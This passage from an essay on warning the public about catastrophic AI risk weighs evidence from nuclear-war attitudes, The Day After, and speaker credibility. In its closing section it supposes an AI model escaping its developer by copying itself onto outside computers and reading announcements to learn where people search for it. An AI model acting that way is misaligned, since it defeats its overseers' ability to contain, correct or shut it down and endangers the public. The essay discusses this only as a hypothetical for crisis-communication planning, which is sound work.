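Most of these people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. They didn't write to politicians, join organisations or sign petitions, although 77 percent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides. Fiske likens them to a cancer patient with a one-in-three chance of dying who carries on with ordinary life and rarely discusses the illness.

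This is mainly evidence against premise 1, since people can evidently believe they are fairly likely to die in a catastrophe and still not be very frightened. It is weaker evidence against premise 2, which concerns people who are frightened. By the 1980s Americans had also had almost four decades to get used to the bomb, whereas many people are hearing about catastrophic AI risk for the first time.

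The television film *The Day After* provides a better test of a sudden reminder. The American network ABC broadcast this drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath in November 1983, and researchers ran dozens of studies of its effects. According to Fiske, people thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast and became more pessimistic about surviving it. Some felt more worried for at least a couple of weeks, and one study found more hopelessness among viewers and non-viewers alike. The extra attention faded after several weeks. Study after study found no change in people's views on nuclear policy, and the White House, Congress and the networks did not receive large numbers of protests. Some viewers did contact antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

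Sandman and Lanard describe a similar pattern in reactions to terrorism and SARS, in which people overreact briefly and then settle into a new normal. They suggest, in what they admit is a metaphor, that people have a fairly steady level of fearfulness and move it from one worry to another. The film studies support the claim that such reactions are brief, but they don't show whether the fear moved to another worry.

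The earlier research gives little support to what Trippenbach and colleagues say about *The Day After*. They count it among the films that mobilised the public, and argue that its audience could relate nuclear war to Hiroshima and to memories of the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But the film mobilised few people, and when Americans described nuclear war to interviewers, they used about twice as many abstract images as concrete ones. The film may have mattered more through its effect on President Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

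Researchers disagreed about why so many people did nothing. Peter Sandman and the communication scholar JoAnn Valenti argued in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) that most Americans were "psychically numbed", a phrase they took from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, rather than indifferent or terrified. They thought people were working hard not to feel their fear, and that more frightening speeches would only deepen the numbness. They cite an evening when a speaker was describing a nuclear explosion in the audience's own town and somebody interrupted to ask, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

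Fiske thought a simpler explanation was possible. If people are right that nothing they do will affect the outcome, it is reasonable for them to get on with their lives, and there is no need to assume they are hiding terror. Researchers who themselves worry about nuclear war can also easily overestimate how much other people do.

If Sandman and Valenti are right, frank warnings about AI could do psychological harm that polls don't detect. Their theory is hard to test, because a numb person and an unconcerned one may give a pollster the same answer. Fiske wrote that settling the question would take in-depth interviews with a representative sample, which apparently nobody had done. But neither explanation predicts panic, and both imply that a frightening message should offer people something useful to do.

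Other findings support that advice. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw found in 1983 that antinuclear activists worried more about nuclear war than other people did, and considered it more likely, but were more confident that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought war was likely and impossible to prevent, but expected to survive it and reported little worry. People's actions seem to have depended less on how frightened they were than on what they thought would work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, the campaign for a nuclear freeze attracted millions of new activists in 1982 because it gave them credible hope.

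A few people reacted in ways that would worry someone who favors withholding warnings. One preliminary survey identified a group who believed that the prospect of nuclear war justified immediate gratification, but it did not measure whether they acted on that belief.

The nuclear evidence is also old and uneven. Many of the studies of *The Day After* were unpublished conference papers, and some used only college students. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research published since the Cold War. Of 18,505 articles screened, only 256 met the review's criteria, and many of those were scattered, one-off studies. The review excluded research on clinical mental health, so it can't show how many people the threat made ill.

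### A speaker who is building the hazard

An AI executive who warns of catastrophe is more like the owner of a chemical plant announcing that it might explode than like a weather service, which neither causes tornadoes nor can stop them. The obvious response to the executive is to ask why the company is still building the technology, a question forecasters don't have to face.

People sometimes find speakers more convincing when they seem to argue against their own interests. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument about the powers of the courts, which they attributed to a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody that courts should have less power, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor in arguing that they should have more. By the same reasoning, a company that admits its product is dangerous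 should be easier to believe than one that calls it safe.

This only works if the audience thinks the admission is costly. Serazio and others suspect that talk of extinction helps to sell AI. The effect of that suspicion follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. If she believes a speaker would warn her 80 percent of the time when the danger was real and 10 percent of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise her estimate to 47 percent. If she believes an AI company would warn her just as often when the danger was real, but 60 percent of the time when it wasn't because warnings attract investors, the same warning should raise her estimate to only 13 percent.

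AI executives have little public goodwill to begin with, a Quinnipiac University poll found in September. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a CNBC survey that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Sixty-nine percent did not trust Sam Altman, and only 35 percent trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who did best. Opinion was milder in the five-country survey reported by Trippenbach and colleagues, where 42 percent believed that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 percent believed that they did.

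These questions are mostly about whether the executives behave well, not whether their warnings are true. A person can distrust a factory's owner and, for that very reason, believe him when he says the factory leaks. That may be why about half of POLITICO's respondents thought the AI leaders' warnings were sincere, although other polls found little trust in those leaders.

In a survey of American communities published in 1997, the risk researchers Richard Peters, Vincent Covello and David McCallum found that companies gained the most trust when people saw them as caring about the public, which people do not expect of a company. A candid warning from an AI company could create that impression, but the company might lose it by releasing a more powerful model soon afterward.

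The speaker's position therefore makes panic less likely, because many listeners will discount the warning. But they will also discount reassurance. If an AI company stays silent and the public hears of the danger from somebody else, the company will have little credibility left when it tries to calm people, as Metropolitan Edison found at Three Mile Island.

A warning about AI also gives people somebody to blame and something to demand. Unlike a hurricane, AI is made by people, so voters can ask a company to stop or a government to make it stop. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article recommended anger at those responsible for the arms race as a remedy for numbness, because anger turns people's attention outward and leads to action. AI executives may find this remedy less appealing, since they are the ones responsible and a few angry people are dangerous.

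### Two announcements

The disaster evidence is more relevant to some AI warnings than to others. The head of an AI company might warn that "our models may escape control within ten years" or that "a model escaped an hour ago". In the second case, the model has copied itself onto computers outside the company, and the staff can't shut it down.

| | Ten-year warning | Escape alert |
|---|---|---|
| Closest evidence | Nuclear attitudes and asteroid 2024 YR4 | Hawaii, Oxford Street and Three Mile Island |
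| Likely early reactions | Argument, some worry, avoidance | Checking the news, calling family, perhaps withdrawing cash |
| People best placed to act | Legislators, voters and the company | Engineers, network operators and governments |
| What a short delay could reveal | Almost nothing | Whether the report is true and whether the staff can contain the model |

Studies of burning buildings have almost no bearing on the ten-year warning, because people would have time to think and there would be no exit to rush for. The studies are somewhat more relevant to the escape alert. The false missile alert in Hawaii is even more relevant to the escape alert, and people there mostly looked for information or took shelter.

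But that alert told people what to do, and the danger would have been over in minutes. An escaped model might stay at large for weeks, and nobody would know where it was or what it could do. On Oxford Street, that kind of uncertainty was associated with more pushing and less cooperation. Three Mile Island suggests that many people would also go beyond the official advice, for instance by emptying their bank accounts when told only to update their software. These cases make Premise 2 harder to dismiss for the escape alert, although none of them shows that most frightened people would panic. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are the nearest real examples, but the companies reported them afterwards, so they don't show how people behave while a model is loose.

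A short delay is easier to defend for the escape alert, partly because the report could be wrong. As with the Thai tsunami, the choice depends on the chance that the danger is real (*q*) and the cost of a false alarm (*F*), but the harm at stake is now only what an hour's delay would add (*L*). If an hour's investigation would settle the question, waiting is better when:

*qL* < (1 − *q*)*F*

If *q* is 20 percent, the company should wait if the delay would do less than four times as much harm as a false alarm. In 2004, an hour's delay deprived thousands of people on Thai beaches of the chance to walk to higher ground. After a model's escape, the same delay might do most people very little harm, because they could do nothing useful until engineers knew which systems were at risk. If the model was attacking hospitals, delay would do more harm, because staff who were warned could disconnect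 their equipment.

Unlike a storm, an escaped AI model with internet access could also read the announcement and learn where people were searching for it. Police sometimes withhold details of a kidnapping investigation for the same reason. This justifies keeping the search secret, but it does not necessarily justify concealing the escape.

Neither reason justifies the company keeping the news to itself. Within minutes, it would have to tell the government, network operators and any organisation in immediate danger. It would have to tell the public once it had checked the report or there was something people could do in response. It would also need a statement ready in case the news leaked.

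Delaying the ten-year warning has no such justification. Waiting an hour would do no harm but achieve nothing, and a company that fears panic would want to wait for years. Legislators and researchers would lose those years, and the company still could not be certain the warning was right, because only an escape would prove it.
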